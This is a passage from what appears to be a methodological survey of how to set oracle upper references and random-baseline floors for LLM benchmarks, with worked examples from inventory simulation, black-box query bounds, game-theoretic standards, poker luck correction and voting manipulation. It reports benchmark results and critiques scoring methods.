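The upper reference for a model's score should be the optimal player with the same information as the model. That player's strategy is hard to compute in long tasks, and some benchmarks have used a player that knows more than the model. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) gives two examples from retail and inventory management. RetailBench uses a rule that reads simulator data hidden from the model, and AIM-Bench uses the orders that would have been best for the demand that occurred. A model that scores below either reference may have reasoned badly or lacked information.

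Deb and Krishnan built the STOCKTAKE benchmark to compute a reference without those extra facts. The model manages the stock of an electronics importer for 26 weeks and tries to keep the total cost low. Each week it chooses how many units to order, from which supplier, and whether to ship them through the Suez Canal (three weeks at a base price of $4 a unit) or around the Cape (four weeks at $6). It can also order up to 20 units a week by air for $15 each, which arrive the following week. Every unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week, and every unit of unmet demand costs $20. The model also has to write down its reasons for each decision.

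Six hidden processes drive these costs: demand, the health of the cheapest supplier, freight rates, port congestion, product quality and the state of the canal. Each moves between good and bad states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state and how long that state has lasted. The processes are independent of each other and of the model's choices. Before the first week begins, the seed (the number that starts the random generator) therefore fixes all the shocks and readings, so any two players with the same seed face identical events.

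The model receives only symptoms, such as waiting times at the port, and most of them are noisy. The supplier's scorecard is always one grade better than the truth, and a false alarm at the canal produces the same drop in traffic as the first week of a real closure.

The oracle reads the same symptoms. For each process it runs a **Bayes filter**, which keeps a probability for every possible state and updates it weekly:

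$$b_t(x) \;\propto\; Q(y_t \mid x)\sum_{x'} P(x \mid x')\, b_{t-1}(x').$$

The sum moves last week's probabilities forward, using the chance $P$ of passing from state $x'$ to state $x$. The factor $Q$ then gives more weight to states that make the new reading $y_t$ likely, and the filter rescales the results so they add up to 1. Because the processes are independent, six small filters can replace one large filter over every combination of states.

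For example, when tension is heightened, the canal closes the next week with probability 0.5 and has a false alarm with probability 0.2. If traffic then collapses, the probability of a real closure is $0.5/(0.5 + 0.2)$, or about 71%. The fair oracle therefore has to order with a 29% chance of being wrong about the closure, while a clairvoyant would know whether the canal had closed.

To turn these probabilities into a decision, the oracle uses a *rollout policy*:

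1. It draws about 200 possible futures for all six processes, running to the end of the episode.
2. It tests each action on a short menu against every one of those futures, assuming that a simple ordering rule takes over in later weeks.
3. It carries out the action with the lowest estimated average cost, then starts again the following week with new symptoms.

The reference cost for a seed is the average of 20 such runs, since the sampled futures differ each time.

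The floor is a standard rule from inventory management that ignores every symptom. It orders enough each week to bring the units in stock and in transit up to a fixed target, always from the same supplier and through Suez. With average weekly demand $\mu = 20$, variation $\sigma = 4$, a period of $L = 4$ weeks to cover and a safety factor $z = 1.67$, the target is

$$S = \mu L + z\sigma\sqrt{L} = 80 + 13.4 \approx 93 \text{ units}.$$

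A negative score in STOCKTAKE means doing worse than a competent textbook formula, which is a much milder failure than doing worse than random orders.

Low costs are good, so the normalised score subtracts the model's cost from the floor's:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{floor}} - C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{floor}} - C_{\text{oracle}}}.$$

On seed 1 the floor cost \$9,101, the oracle averaged \$6,932, and Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic, spent \$8,539. Its skill is $(9{,}101 - 8{,}539)/(9{,}101 - 6{,}932) = 562/2{,}169 = 0.26$.

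The run's written reasons show how the model lost money. The port was congested from week 17 to week 24, and demand rose towards the end of that period. The model identified the problem in week 16 and skipped its sea order. In week 22 it had no stock, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were already on their way. The congestion it had identified was delaying those units. Four weeks in a row ended with no stock, which cost \$660 to \$823 per week. The oracle kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port had cleared.

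### Noticing a problem and responding to it

Deb and Krishnan ran four models once on each of fifty seeds and finished in July 2026. The seeds contained 283 hidden problems in total. They counted a hidden problem as detected if the model's written reasons named it as a current problem after it began. Another LLM read the reasons and labelled them.

| Model | Mean skill | Median skill | Problems detected | Average delay, weeks | Seeds on which it beat the floor |
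|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 88% | 0.40 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 88% | 0.42 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 87% | 0.32 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.23 | 0.15 | 84% | 0.32 | 28 of 50 |

Detection differs by only four percentage points, while mean skill differs by 0.85. The two models with negative means were also slightly quicker to name the problems. (DeepSeek-V4-Pro's mean is somewhat misleading, since the model beat the floor on more than half the seeds and some very expensive runs pulled the average down.)

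The fair oracle had the same readings as the models, so their low skill can't be explained by facts they had no way of knowing, as it could be with a clairvoyant reference. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models mostly recognise what is happening but then do too little or too much. Claude Sonnet 5 ordered too little on seed 1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a skill of −1.45 on seed 25, where it responded to a two-week canal closure with a four-week freight contract, air shipments and an order for 80 more units, although 117 were already in transit and demand was about 20 a week.

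Deb and Krishnan also measured how often a shortage occurred in weeks when a model had correctly named a problem. In episodes with long port congestion and rising demand, this happened in 34% to 43% of those weeks. But shortages were more common in weeks when a model had noticed a problem than in weeks when it had missed one (34% against 19% for Claude Sonnet 5), presumably because severe problems are easier to notice. They sensibly don't rank the models on this rate.

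The case for "sees well, acts badly" is good but not quite as strong as Deb and Krishnan make it. The detection rate has no baseline to compare it with. A model that complained about all six processes every week would detect every problem without delay, and they don't report false alarms. A Bayes filter also does much more than name a problem. A model can write that the port is congested without estimating how long the congestion will last, and the right order depends on that. Some apparently bad actions may come from bad estimates that the models left out of their written reasons. Asking the models for probabilities each week and comparing them with the filter's would help settle this.

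### Scores above 1 and below the floor

The skill scores exclude one seed, which leaves 49 seeds and 196 runs. In 33 of these runs, the model's skill exceeded 1, meaning it spent less than the oracle did on average. Luck can explain this, just as it can explain a Yahtzee score above the optimal average. For instance, a model may order too little in a week when demand happens to fall.

Deb and Krishnan point out that their oracle isn't optimal for each particular sequence of events, which partly explains the high scores. Contrary to their claim, it isn't optimal on average either. It can order only nothing or enough to meet four or six weeks of expected demand, while the model can choose any number up to 100. It estimates costs with a simplified formula and considers air freight only if the risk of port trouble exceeds 30%. The model may also buy the \$30 canal briefing and the \$25 supplier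 audit, which reveal a hidden state almost exactly, but the oracle never does. In some of the 33 runs, the model may therefore have played better than the oracle.

Averaging over many randomly drawn seeds would separate luck from skill, because no player with the same information can beat an optimal policy in the long run. Repeating a run on the same seed isn't enough, because the same events would reward the same gamble. A clairvoyant reference, which Deb and Krishnan list as future work, would also help. The average cost of the best policy that can't see the future must lie between the clairvoyant's and their oracle's, so the gap between those two limits how far the oracle can be from optimal.

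The excluded seed had negative headroom because the floor cost less than the oracle's average. Perhaps the oracle spent money on protection against problems that didn't occur. A negative denominator reverses the scores, so a run cheaper than both references gets a negative score. Three more seeds have headroom below \$700. Saving \$350 is worth at least half a point on those seeds, but only 0.16 on seed 1. Deb and Krishnan flag these three seeds but keep them in the averages.

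The oracle still has an unfair advantage because its filters use the true probabilities, while the model's prompt describes the processes only in words. For instance, the model is told that a canal closure and a false alarm look identical for a week, but not the 0.5 and 0.2 from which the oracle calculates its 71%. So although STOCKTAKE's oracle is fair in what it observes, it is still a known-model oracle. In the two runs above, it had the probability that a congested port stays congested for another week (0.85) and the probability that a canal closure is short, while the models had to guess both.

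One remedy is to print the probabilities in the prompt, though this makes the task more like a calculation. Another is to use an oracle that starts with a range of plausible probabilities and updates it from what it observes. It wouldn't learn much in 26 weeks, because port trouble starts building with a probability of 0.06 in each calm week, which gives at most one or two examples per episode on average. Running the models with and without the printed probabilities would show how much of their shortfall comes from this difference in information.

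### How few questions would be enough

The model receives most observations in STOCKTAKE regardless of what it does. In other tasks, the player decides what to look at, and asking good questions is part of the skill. Setting an upper reference for such a task requires finding the fewest questions that suffice.

*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers bounds of this kind for ORACLE, a benchmark of 96 "black boxes". (The name is unrelated to oracles in the sense used here.) Each box applies a hidden rule to the model's inputs. The model gets 10 or 20 queries, then has to predict the box's output for new inputs, solve a puzzle or beat an opponent with a fixed strategy.

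The general bound comes from counting. If each answer can take $|Y|$ values, then $T$ answers can form at most $|Y|^T$ different sequences. To tell $|H|$ possible rules apart, a player needs at least one sequence for each, so

$$T \ge \left\lceil \frac{\log_2 |H|}{\log_2 |Y|} \right\rceil.$$

A player needs at least 20 yes-or-no questions to be sure of finding the right rule among a million candidates. If a benchmark allows fewer, even a perfect player can't be sure of finding it, and some failures won't reflect a lack of ability.

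For ciphers, the minimum can be as low as one query. If a cipher always replaces a given letter with the same symbol, one query containing every letter reveals the whole key. Yin and colleagues put the minimum at one to three queries for their easy ciphers and two to five for the hard ones. They report that leading models often used all their queries on single letters.

The bound for a cipher assumes the player already knows what kind of cipher it is. A model that doesn't know this needs more queries to rule out other kinds. This is the known-model problem again, and it is worse for hidden computer programs, where there are infinitely many possible rules. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict the calculation for programs to familiar families of algorithms.

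Some of their estimates should also be treated with care. For a circuit with four inputs and eight logic gates, they estimate about $10^{12}$ possible circuits and a minimum of five queries. Their own formula gives about $4.4 \times 10^{13}$ circuits, which raises the minimum to six. But the formula counts wirings that behave identically as different circuits, so neither five nor six is a strict minimum. For a thrown ball, they give three to four queries, about one for each unknown quantity. But each query returns all the ball's coordinates, so two are enough if gravity is known.

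Their recipe for circuits is to enter all zeros, then a single 1 in each position, plus a few extra queries for circuits with several layers. This can't identify which two inputs a single AND gate uses, since the gate outputs 1 only if both are 1. With four input wires, there are six possible pairs, and the gate outputs 0 on the first five queries whichever pair it uses. The recipe allows one more query for a single layer, but one yes-or-no answer can't pick out one pair from six.

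The flaw matters for judging models. Yin and colleagues show a run in which o4-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI, explored a circuit with eight inputs. It tried all zeros, each input set to 1 on its own, and one pair of inputs set to 1, then got every test question wrong. They call this exploration inefficient, though it nearly matches their own recipe. Better evidence of inefficiency comes from an experiment in which they withheld all answers until the last query. Three models, including o4-mini, did about as well as when they saw each answer immediately, which suggests that the models weren't using the answers to choose better questions.

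The model scores date from July and August 2025, so they are weak evidence about current systems. OpenAI's o3 ranked first, scoring more than 70% on most of the easy boxes and about 40% on most of the hard ones. The bounds depend only on the boxes, so they don't become outdated in the same way, but they need correcting before anyone uses them as an upper reference.

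## Choosing the upper reference when there are opponents

In the inventory task, the model's orders did not affect the probability that ports clogged or canals closed. But an opponent may choose its action based on what it expects the model to do. The best action is therefore undefined without an assumption about how the opponent will play, just as the best ballot in the three-candidate election depended on how the others voted.

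### Rock-paper-scissors and three standards

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then earns $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$ a round on average, rock earns 0, and scissors loses 0.25. Always playing paper is the *best response* to this opponent, meaning the choice with the highest expected payoff against the opponent's strategy.

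An opponent who notices that the player always chooses paper will switch to scissors and win every round. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action a third of the time. A player who does this averages 0 against any opponent. Against the rock-heavy opponent, equilibrium play therefore scores 0.25 a round less than always choosing paper, but no opponent can exploit it.

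*Exploitability* puts a number on the danger. *StratFormer* (2026), a study of how programs learn to exploit their opponents, defines it for a strategy $\sigma$ as

$$\varepsilon(\sigma) = v(\mathrm{BR}(\sigma), \sigma) - v^{*},$$

where the first term is what an opponent earns by best-responding to $\sigma$, and $v^{*}$ is what that opponent earns if both sides play an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, $v^{*} = 0$.

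| Strategy | Payoff against the rock-heavy opponent | Payoff against an equilibrium opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Each action a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half rock, a quarter each of the others | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The strategy in the second row is both the equilibrium strategy and the random baseline. The oracle and the baseline therefore have the same exploitability, so the headroom is zero and the test can't distinguish a perfect player from one that picks at random without knowing the rules. Against the rock-heavy opponent, the headroom is 0.25.

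The coincidence comes from the symmetry of rock-paper-scissors. In the heads-or-tails game from the discussion of linear programming, the first player can guarantee an average of 0.2, while random play guarantees only 0. Random play therefore has an exploitability of 0.2, which gives a benchmark a gap to measure.

Comparing the model with the best response measures how much of the possible gain against a known opponent it achieved. The payoff against an equilibrium opponent measures how much payoff the model gives up even when nobody is trying to exploit its habits. Exploitability measures how much an opponent who had studied the model could win from it. Always playing paper is the best strategy in the table by the first standard and joint worst by the third, so researchers have to state which standard a benchmark uses. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language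 Models* (2026) warns that scoring against fixed opponents can reward brittle players that have only found one opponent's flaw.

A best response is usually the easiest of these to compute, because a fixed opponent can be treated as part of the environment, which leaves a single-player problem. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) computes best responses for miniature poker games. In Leduc, one of these games, a perfect adversary could win 2.375 big blinds a hand from an opponent that plays at random, but 3.208 from a program that bluffs with pairs. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.) The paper reports the share of this maximum that a player wins, which makes results against different opponents comparable. It gives the range of the share as 0 to 1, but a player who loses chips has a negative share.

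For small games, linear programming gives exact exploitability. In larger ones, researchers can train a program to beat the strategy being tested, but another program might win more, so the result is only a lower bound. *NashDreamer* (2026) trains ten such adversaries and keeps the most successful. It also checks whether that adversary earns at least as much as the strategy earns against a copy of itself. If it earns less, the search has failed, and a low figure is not evidence that the strategy is safe.

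### When one player's gain is not the other's loss

Equilibrium is a much less reliable reference outside zero-sum games. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which two players each choose A or B. Each player loses 8 if both choose A and gets 1 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Suppose the row player picks at random. A column player who best-responds always chooses B and averages 0.5, while the row player averages 3. If the column player instead follows the equilibrium that Liu and colleagues consider, choosing A a third of the time, the column player averages −1/6 and the row player averages 2/3. Liu and colleagues conclude that payoffs measure reasoning poorly, since the better reasoner earns less, and instead estimate how many steps ahead a model thinks.

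The example shows that comparing the two players' payoffs is a mistake. It is a weaker objection to calibrating payoffs within one seat, which doesn't use the other seat's payoff. A random column player would average −0.5 against the same opponent, so the best response is one point better than the baseline and the equilibrium strategy is a third of a point better.

The game also has two more equilibria, in which one player chooses A and the other B, so a player's equilibrium payoff can be 5, 0 or 2/3. The rules don't determine which of these to use as the reference. In two-player zero-sum games, a player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, which is one reason so many benchmarks use these games.

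### When the best strategy is a mixture

If the optimal strategy is to play each action a third of the time, no single action can be marked wrong. A model that answers "rock" may be randomising perfectly or may answer "rock" every time. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the model's probabilities, either by asking the model for them or by repeating the question in fresh conversations. Repetition needs many answers for a precise estimate. At a true probability of one half, 120 answers give a margin of error of about ±9 percentage points, and 480 give about ±4.5.

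Language models are also bad at producing random choices, so a model may correctly choose to randomise and still fail to do so. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) separates the decision to randomise from its execution. Two players each have seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each round, both choose an unused horse at the same time, and the faster one earns a point (a tie splits it). Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium, because against a random order each horse is equally likely to meet any of the opponent's, so no plan does better than another. Before every choice, the software gives the model a randomly drawn horse, which the model only has to accept in order to randomise.

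Yang measures acceptance with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the choices. One hypothesis is that the model means to randomise and usually takes the suggested horse. The other is that it ignores the suggestion. With $n$ horses left, the first gives the suggested horse a probability of $1 - \frac{n-1}{n}\eta$, where $\eta = 0.4$ allows for lapses, and the second gives it $1/n$. If seven horses remain, accepting the suggestion multiplies the odds in favour of randomising by 4.6, and refusing multiplies them by 0.4. A model with its own source of randomness would wrongly appear to be following a plan.

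Five models from early 2025 played ten tournaments per pairing. The weaker ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini, mostly ignored the random horse under every prompt. The stronger ones used it much more when told in the prompt that uniform random choice is the equilibrium. But against weak opponents they went back to choosing deliberately and won by exploiting predictable play, which would count as a lapse under an equilibrium reference but as good play under a best-response reference.

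*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) provides newer evidence from a game that two players, Row and Column, play once. Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left or Right. Row earns $k$ for Top and Left, 2 for Bottom and Right, and 1 otherwise. Column earns 1 for Top and Left or Bottom and Right, and 2 otherwise. In equilibrium, each player's mixture must leave the other player indifferent between their two actions. Row therefore plays Top half the time for any $k$, and Column plays Left with probability $1/k$, so raising $k$ should change only Column's behaviour.

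It changed Row's choices. At $k = 8$, six models that reasoned before answering chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, and 96% of people had done the same in a 2001 experiment. Foster read a sample of the written reasoning. In all 48 sampled replies from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5 (as Column), the model worked out the equilibrium mixture and then argued for one action.

A model can match the equilibrium on average without ever mixing. At $k = 2$, Gemma 4 in Row's seat chose the action listed first in all 1,440 replies. Because Foster had listed each action first in half the prompts, each action's pooled share was exactly 50%, the equilibrium figure.

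Foster also told the models to choose an action with a stated probability. Their average error was between 15 and 19 percentage points without help and at most 3 with a tool that returned random numbers. So the models can carry out a mixture if they have the tool and the probabilities, but in the game some seldom used the tool when Row's prize was high. To measure how much an opponent could gain from each model's weaknesses, Foster used half of the model's replies to choose the opponent's best action and the other half to test it, so that chance patterns in one half wouldn't count as weaknesses. With the tool available, this opponent gained about 4% to 14% over its equilibrium payoff against four of the models, but nothing distinguishable from zero against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

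But Row's habit of choosing Top doesn't always lower its payoff. Without the tool, GPT-6 Luna as Column chose Left in 23.1% of replies at $k = 8$, compared with 12.5% in equilibrium. Against that player, Top earns 2.62 on average and Bottom 1.77. The models' choice of Top would therefore be the best response to Luna, but it would be a serious weakness against an opponent who expected it.

### One number between random and equilibrium play

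Quantal response models describe players who make mistakes, but make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the usual version, player $i$ chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\sigma_i(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda U_i(a')}},$$

where $U_i(a)$ is the expected payoff of $a$ against the other players. If $\lambda = 0$, all actions are equally likely, which is the random baseline. As $\lambda$ grows, the player comes closer to always choosing the best action. Against the rock-heavy opponent, a player with $\lambda = 1$ picks paper 42% of the time, and one with $\lambda = 10$ picks it 92% of the time. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, all players respond to each other in this noisy way, and large values of $\lambda$ lead towards an ordinary equilibrium.

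The parameter $\lambda$ looks like a ready-made scale from floor to oracle. *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) estimates it for seven models in two games. In the bluffing game, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, may claim a higher one, and loses 4 if the opponent catches the bluff. In the other, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. The paper's human figures come from earlier experiments on other games.

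| Player | λ, bluffing | λ, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.06 | 1.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| People (literature) | 2.0 | 2.5 |

At face value, nearly all the models are closer to random play than people are, but the comparison is unreliable because $\lambda$ depends on the units of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten makes $\lambda$ one tenth as large for the same behaviour. Values of $\lambda$ for people in games with other payoffs are therefore not on the same scale unless someone has converted them.

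Pechon-Elkins and Chun suggest that the estimates are low because the models play close to equilibrium, where all actions earn about the same and their choices provide little information about $\lambda$. Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case, since uniform play fits every value of $\lambda$ equally well. But this can't explain the result for Claude Haiku 4.5, which bluffed 73% of the time with low numbers, compared with a supposed equilibrium rate of 34%. The 34% figure is itself doubtful, because it is paired with an opponent who challenges every claim of 5 or 6, and a bluff of 6 always fails against such an opponent. Pechon-Elkins and Chun say that their solution is approximate. They also found that Claude Haiku's bluffing rate fell from 59% to zero when the game was described more plainly.

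A deeper objection is that the single parameter merges errors, beliefs and preferences. The formula needs $U_i(a)$, so the researcher has to assume the model's preferences and its beliefs about what the opponent will do. If either assumption is wrong, sensible choices look like noise. In any single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting earns more than cooperating whatever the other player does. The estimate treats each round separately, so a model that cooperates steadily, perhaps to keep the other side cooperating, gets a $\lambda$ near zero, just like one that flips a coin. The seven models together cooperated in about 70% of choices, and six of them have a $\lambda$ of 0.01, but these low values don't show that they played at random.

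*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) fits two parameters to separate shallow reasoning from noisy choice. A level-0 player picks at random, and a player at level $k$ responds to a mixture of the lower levels. The first parameter, $\tau$, is the average level, and the second is how consistently the player chooses the better action. DeepSeek-R1 has a $\tau$ of 0.08 in one competitive game and 4.23 in a cooperative one, so $\tau$ is hardly a stable property of the model. The method assumes that a model tries to maximize only its own payoff. It also could not distinguish equilibrium play from level 0 in rock-paper-scissors.

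A more direct remedy is to ask the model for its beliefs. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three small open models play five games with hidden information, including two miniature poker games. At every decision, they used a separate prompt to ask the model what it believed about the opponent's hidden cards or position. They compared the stated belief with the probabilities that would be correct against an equilibrium opponent, and the model's action with the best response to the belief it had stated.

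The models' stated beliefs covered only 16% to 29% of the distance from a uniform guess to the correct probabilities. Their actions covered only 5% to 24% of the distance from chance to full consistency with those beliefs. A single fitted $\lambda$ would have blended these two failures. However, the models have only 12 to 14 billion parameters, and some of the inconsistency may come from the wording, because the two prompts described the opponent differently.

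### A poker benchmark and its luck correction

Full-scale poker has no exact solution to score against, so *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) uses a strong program as the opponent in two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. The program, GTO Wizard AI, learned by playing against itself and computes its strategy during the hand. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last computer poker championship, by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands. By comparison, strong professionals win about 5 per hundred.

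Using an equilibrium opponent provides an upper reference with almost no extra work. The players alternate seats, so two equilibrium players average 0 against each other, and no player can average more than 0 against a true equilibrium. A model's average loss to this opponent is therefore its optimality gap.

Luck makes that average hard to measure. The benchmark uses a method named AIVAT, which subtracts an estimate of the luck in each hand:

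$$\text{adjusted result} = \text{result} - \sum_t \bigl(V(e_t) - \mathbb{E}[V(e)]\bigr).$$

Here $e_t$ is a chance event such as a dealt card, and $V$ is an estimate of how good the model's position is after that event. If a card improves the position by 3 big blinds more than the average card, the method subtracts 3 big blinds from the result. Over many deals, the corrections average zero even if $V$ is inaccurate, so a bad estimate adds noise without favouring either side. The method corrects for the opponent's random choices in the same way, using their known probabilities. It also averages over every hand that the opponent would have played the same way.

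GPT-5.4's results show how much this matters. Over 5,000 hands, it won 29.1 big blinds per hundred hands. Averaging over the opponent's possible hands cuts this to 5.5. Subtracting 9.6 for luck in the cards and 13.8 for luck in the opponent's choices leaves a loss of 17.8. According to Provost and colleagues, the method reduces the standard deviation about threefold. The number of hands required grows with the square of the standard deviation, so 5,000 hands with the method give about the same precision as roughly 50,000 without it.

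| Player | Raw result per 100 hands | Adjusted result | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −44.7 | −30.1 | 3.9 |
| Always folds | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| Random actions | −301.7 | −284.9 | 15.1 |

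The top three are too close together to rank. Later models do better. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 with an ordinary prompt. It lost only 5.7 when software selected expert-written advice for each situation and ruled out unsuitable actions, so that result reflects the experts' rules as well as the model. Slumbot lost 19.4, more than GPT-5.5 did in either setup, so a general-purpose model can now lose less to this opponent than a former champion program did.

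GTO Wizard AI isn't an exact equilibrium. Provost and colleagues describe its exploitability as close to zero but give no measured value, and beating Slumbot doesn't show how exploitable it is. A best response would probably earn slightly more against it than the 0 that the benchmark uses as its ceiling. In the small games of Kingston and colleagues, the reference strategy's exploitability is known to be at most 0.013% of the largest payoff.

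The bigger limitation is that even a perfect equilibrium opponent doesn't punish a player for choosing reasonable actions with the wrong frequencies, as in the rock-paper-scissors table. Provost and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark detects only actions that lose money against perfect play. They found that, before the first shared cards appear, GPT-5.3 makes a second raise only with the very best hands. An opponent who knew this could fold and save money, but GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to individual players. GPT-5.3's loss of 16 therefore probably understates what a well-prepared opponent could win from it.

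### Graded programs where no oracle exists

For games without an equilibrium solver, a ladder of ordinary game programs is a workable substitute. Li and colleagues use one in BotzoneBench and guard against some of the problems above. Where enough programs exist, they put up to four on each rung and prefer ones that use different methods, so that a model can't move up by exploiting one program's flaw. Each model plays every seat equally often, and all models face the same 32 random seeds.

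The identical seeds make comparisons fairer, but they don't remove luck the way AIVAT does. At 20 hands per poker match, 64 matches come to 1,280 hands. GPT-5.4's raw result was still off by 47 big blinds per hundred hands after 5,000 hands.

The ladder also doesn't measure how far apart players are in strength. Win rates of 70% to 90% between neighbouring rungs correspond to Elo gaps of about 150 to 380 points, so one step can be more than twice as large as another. In chess, the step up from the random player was too wide. Four of the five flagship models won no games at Level 1, so the ladder can't be used to rank those four.

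Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached the top of the poker ladder, but the GTO Wizard benchmark suggests how much room for improvement that position can leave. Gemini 3 Pro lost 30 big blinds per hundred hands on that benchmark, nearly twice as much as GPT-5.3. A ladder also assumes that players can be ranked in a single order of strength, but in rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper beats always playing rock, which beats always playing scissors, which beats always playing paper.

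The programs on each rung are fixed, so researchers could partly solve this problem by training an adversary against each program, as *NashDreamer* does to estimate exploitability. The adversary's win rate would be a lower bound on the best response's win rate. A model that wins 55% of its games against a program would be close to that bound if the adversary wins 60%, but far below it if the adversary wins 99%.

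## Computing the random baseline

Random play needs no solver, so the lower reference is much cheaper to compute than any of the upper ones. It still depends on choices that the researcher has to make, and some published values follow almost entirely from one such choice. The procedure is short:

1. List the valid actions in each situation.
2. Fix a probability for each of them. The usual choice is to make them all equally likely.
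3. If the list is short enough to go through, calculate the payoff of every action and take the average. The result is exact.
4. If play runs over many steps, carry the probabilities forward from step to step, or let a random player play many games and average its scores.

For a test with $N$ instances, where instance $i$ has valid actions $B_i$, probabilities $\pi_i$ and payoffs $u_i$, the baseline is

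$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i, \qquad r_i = \sum_{q \in B_i} \pi_i(q)\,u_i(q).$$

When a single action determines the outcome and all valid actions are equally likely, the chance of success $r_i$ is the number of successful actions divided by the number of valid ones. In the three-voter election, this was 2/6.

The random baseline is the average of each test case's chance of a correct random pick, which can differ from the number of cases divided by the total number of candidates. In *AgenticPosesRanker* (2026), a model has to pick the best of several computed ways for a drug molecule to sit in a protein. The ten test cases have between 5 and 20 candidates each, 162 in total, and averaging the chance for each case gives a baseline of about 7.7%. Dividing 10 by 162 gives 6.2%, which is too low because a case with few candidates raises the average chance more than a case with many lowers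 it.

"At random" also needs a definition. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) asks questions about computer security in which any number of six options may be right, and only an exactly matching set counts. A guesser who first picks the size of the set at random, then the options, is right 1.74% of the time. One who always picks two options at random is right 2.9% of the time. *CyberSOCEval* gives these two figures as the expected range, but other ways of guessing score outside it. Choosing among all 63 non-empty sets with equal probability gives 1.6%. Always picking one option at random gives 5.7%, because 201 of the benchmark's 588 questions have a single right answer and the guesser finds it one time in six. The highest of these four baselines is over three times the lowest, though none of the guessers uses any knowledge of security.

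### What random ballots achieve

The voting benchmark has at most 120 ballots per election, so Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues could average over all of them without any sampling. In the elections where some ballot helps, a random ballot has these chances:

| Voting rule | Finds a profitable ballot | Finds an optimal ballot | Dishonest without benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 12.81% | 12.14% | 79.97% |
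| Approval | 18.65% | 17.92% | 74.06% |
| Copeland | 21.72% | 18.69% | 71.06% |
| Plurality | 26.94% | 26.11% | 65.83% |
| Instant runoff | 29.93% | 28.93% | 62.85% |
| All five | 22.01% | 20.76% | 70.75% |

The 22% success rate overstates how well random voting performs. Its average gain over honest voting is only 0.05 places in the voter's ranking, compared with 1.26 for the oracle. Each success gains at least one place, so successes alone add at least 0.22 to the average, and ballots that elect somebody worse must cancel most of that. Random voting therefore achieves 22% of the oracle's performance by success rate but 4% by average gain. A researcher who reports both measures for a model needs a random baseline for each.

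The random baseline varies by voting rule, so the overall figure of 22.01% is of little use for judging a model under a single rule. The Borda baseline is presumably low because a helpful ballot often has to raise one candidate and lower another, so relatively few rankings help.

The floor also varies between elections under the same rule. Under plurality, a candidate who loses when the model votes honestly can become the best achievable winner only if the model ranks that candidate first. Every manipulable plurality election therefore has exactly one optimal first choice, and a random ballot matches it with probability 1/3, 1/4 or 1/5, depending on the number of candidates. These fractions average 26.11%, the value in the table. A 28% success rate would be above chance in elections with four or five candidates but below it in those with three. If a technical fault removed most of the five-candidate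 elections from a run, the floor would rise even though the model had not changed. Storing $r_i$ with each instance avoids this problem, because averaging the stored values gives the correct floor for any subset.

### Ballots that differ only on paper

In the elections where no ballot helps, random voting has a false-manipulation rate of 92.76%. The figure sounds like a finding about elections, but it follows from the number of ballots alone. The benchmark counts every valid ballot except the single honest one as a false manipulation, so a random ballot is counted with probability $1 - 1/|B|$. For rankings of three, four and five candidates that is 83.3%, 95.8% and 99.2%. For approval sets it is 87.5%, 93.8% and 96.9%. Averaging over the four ranking rules and approval voting gives 92.76%. (This and the rest of the arithmetic on false manipulation apply the definitions of Mousavi Davoudi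 and colleagues; the paper doesn't give the breakdown.)

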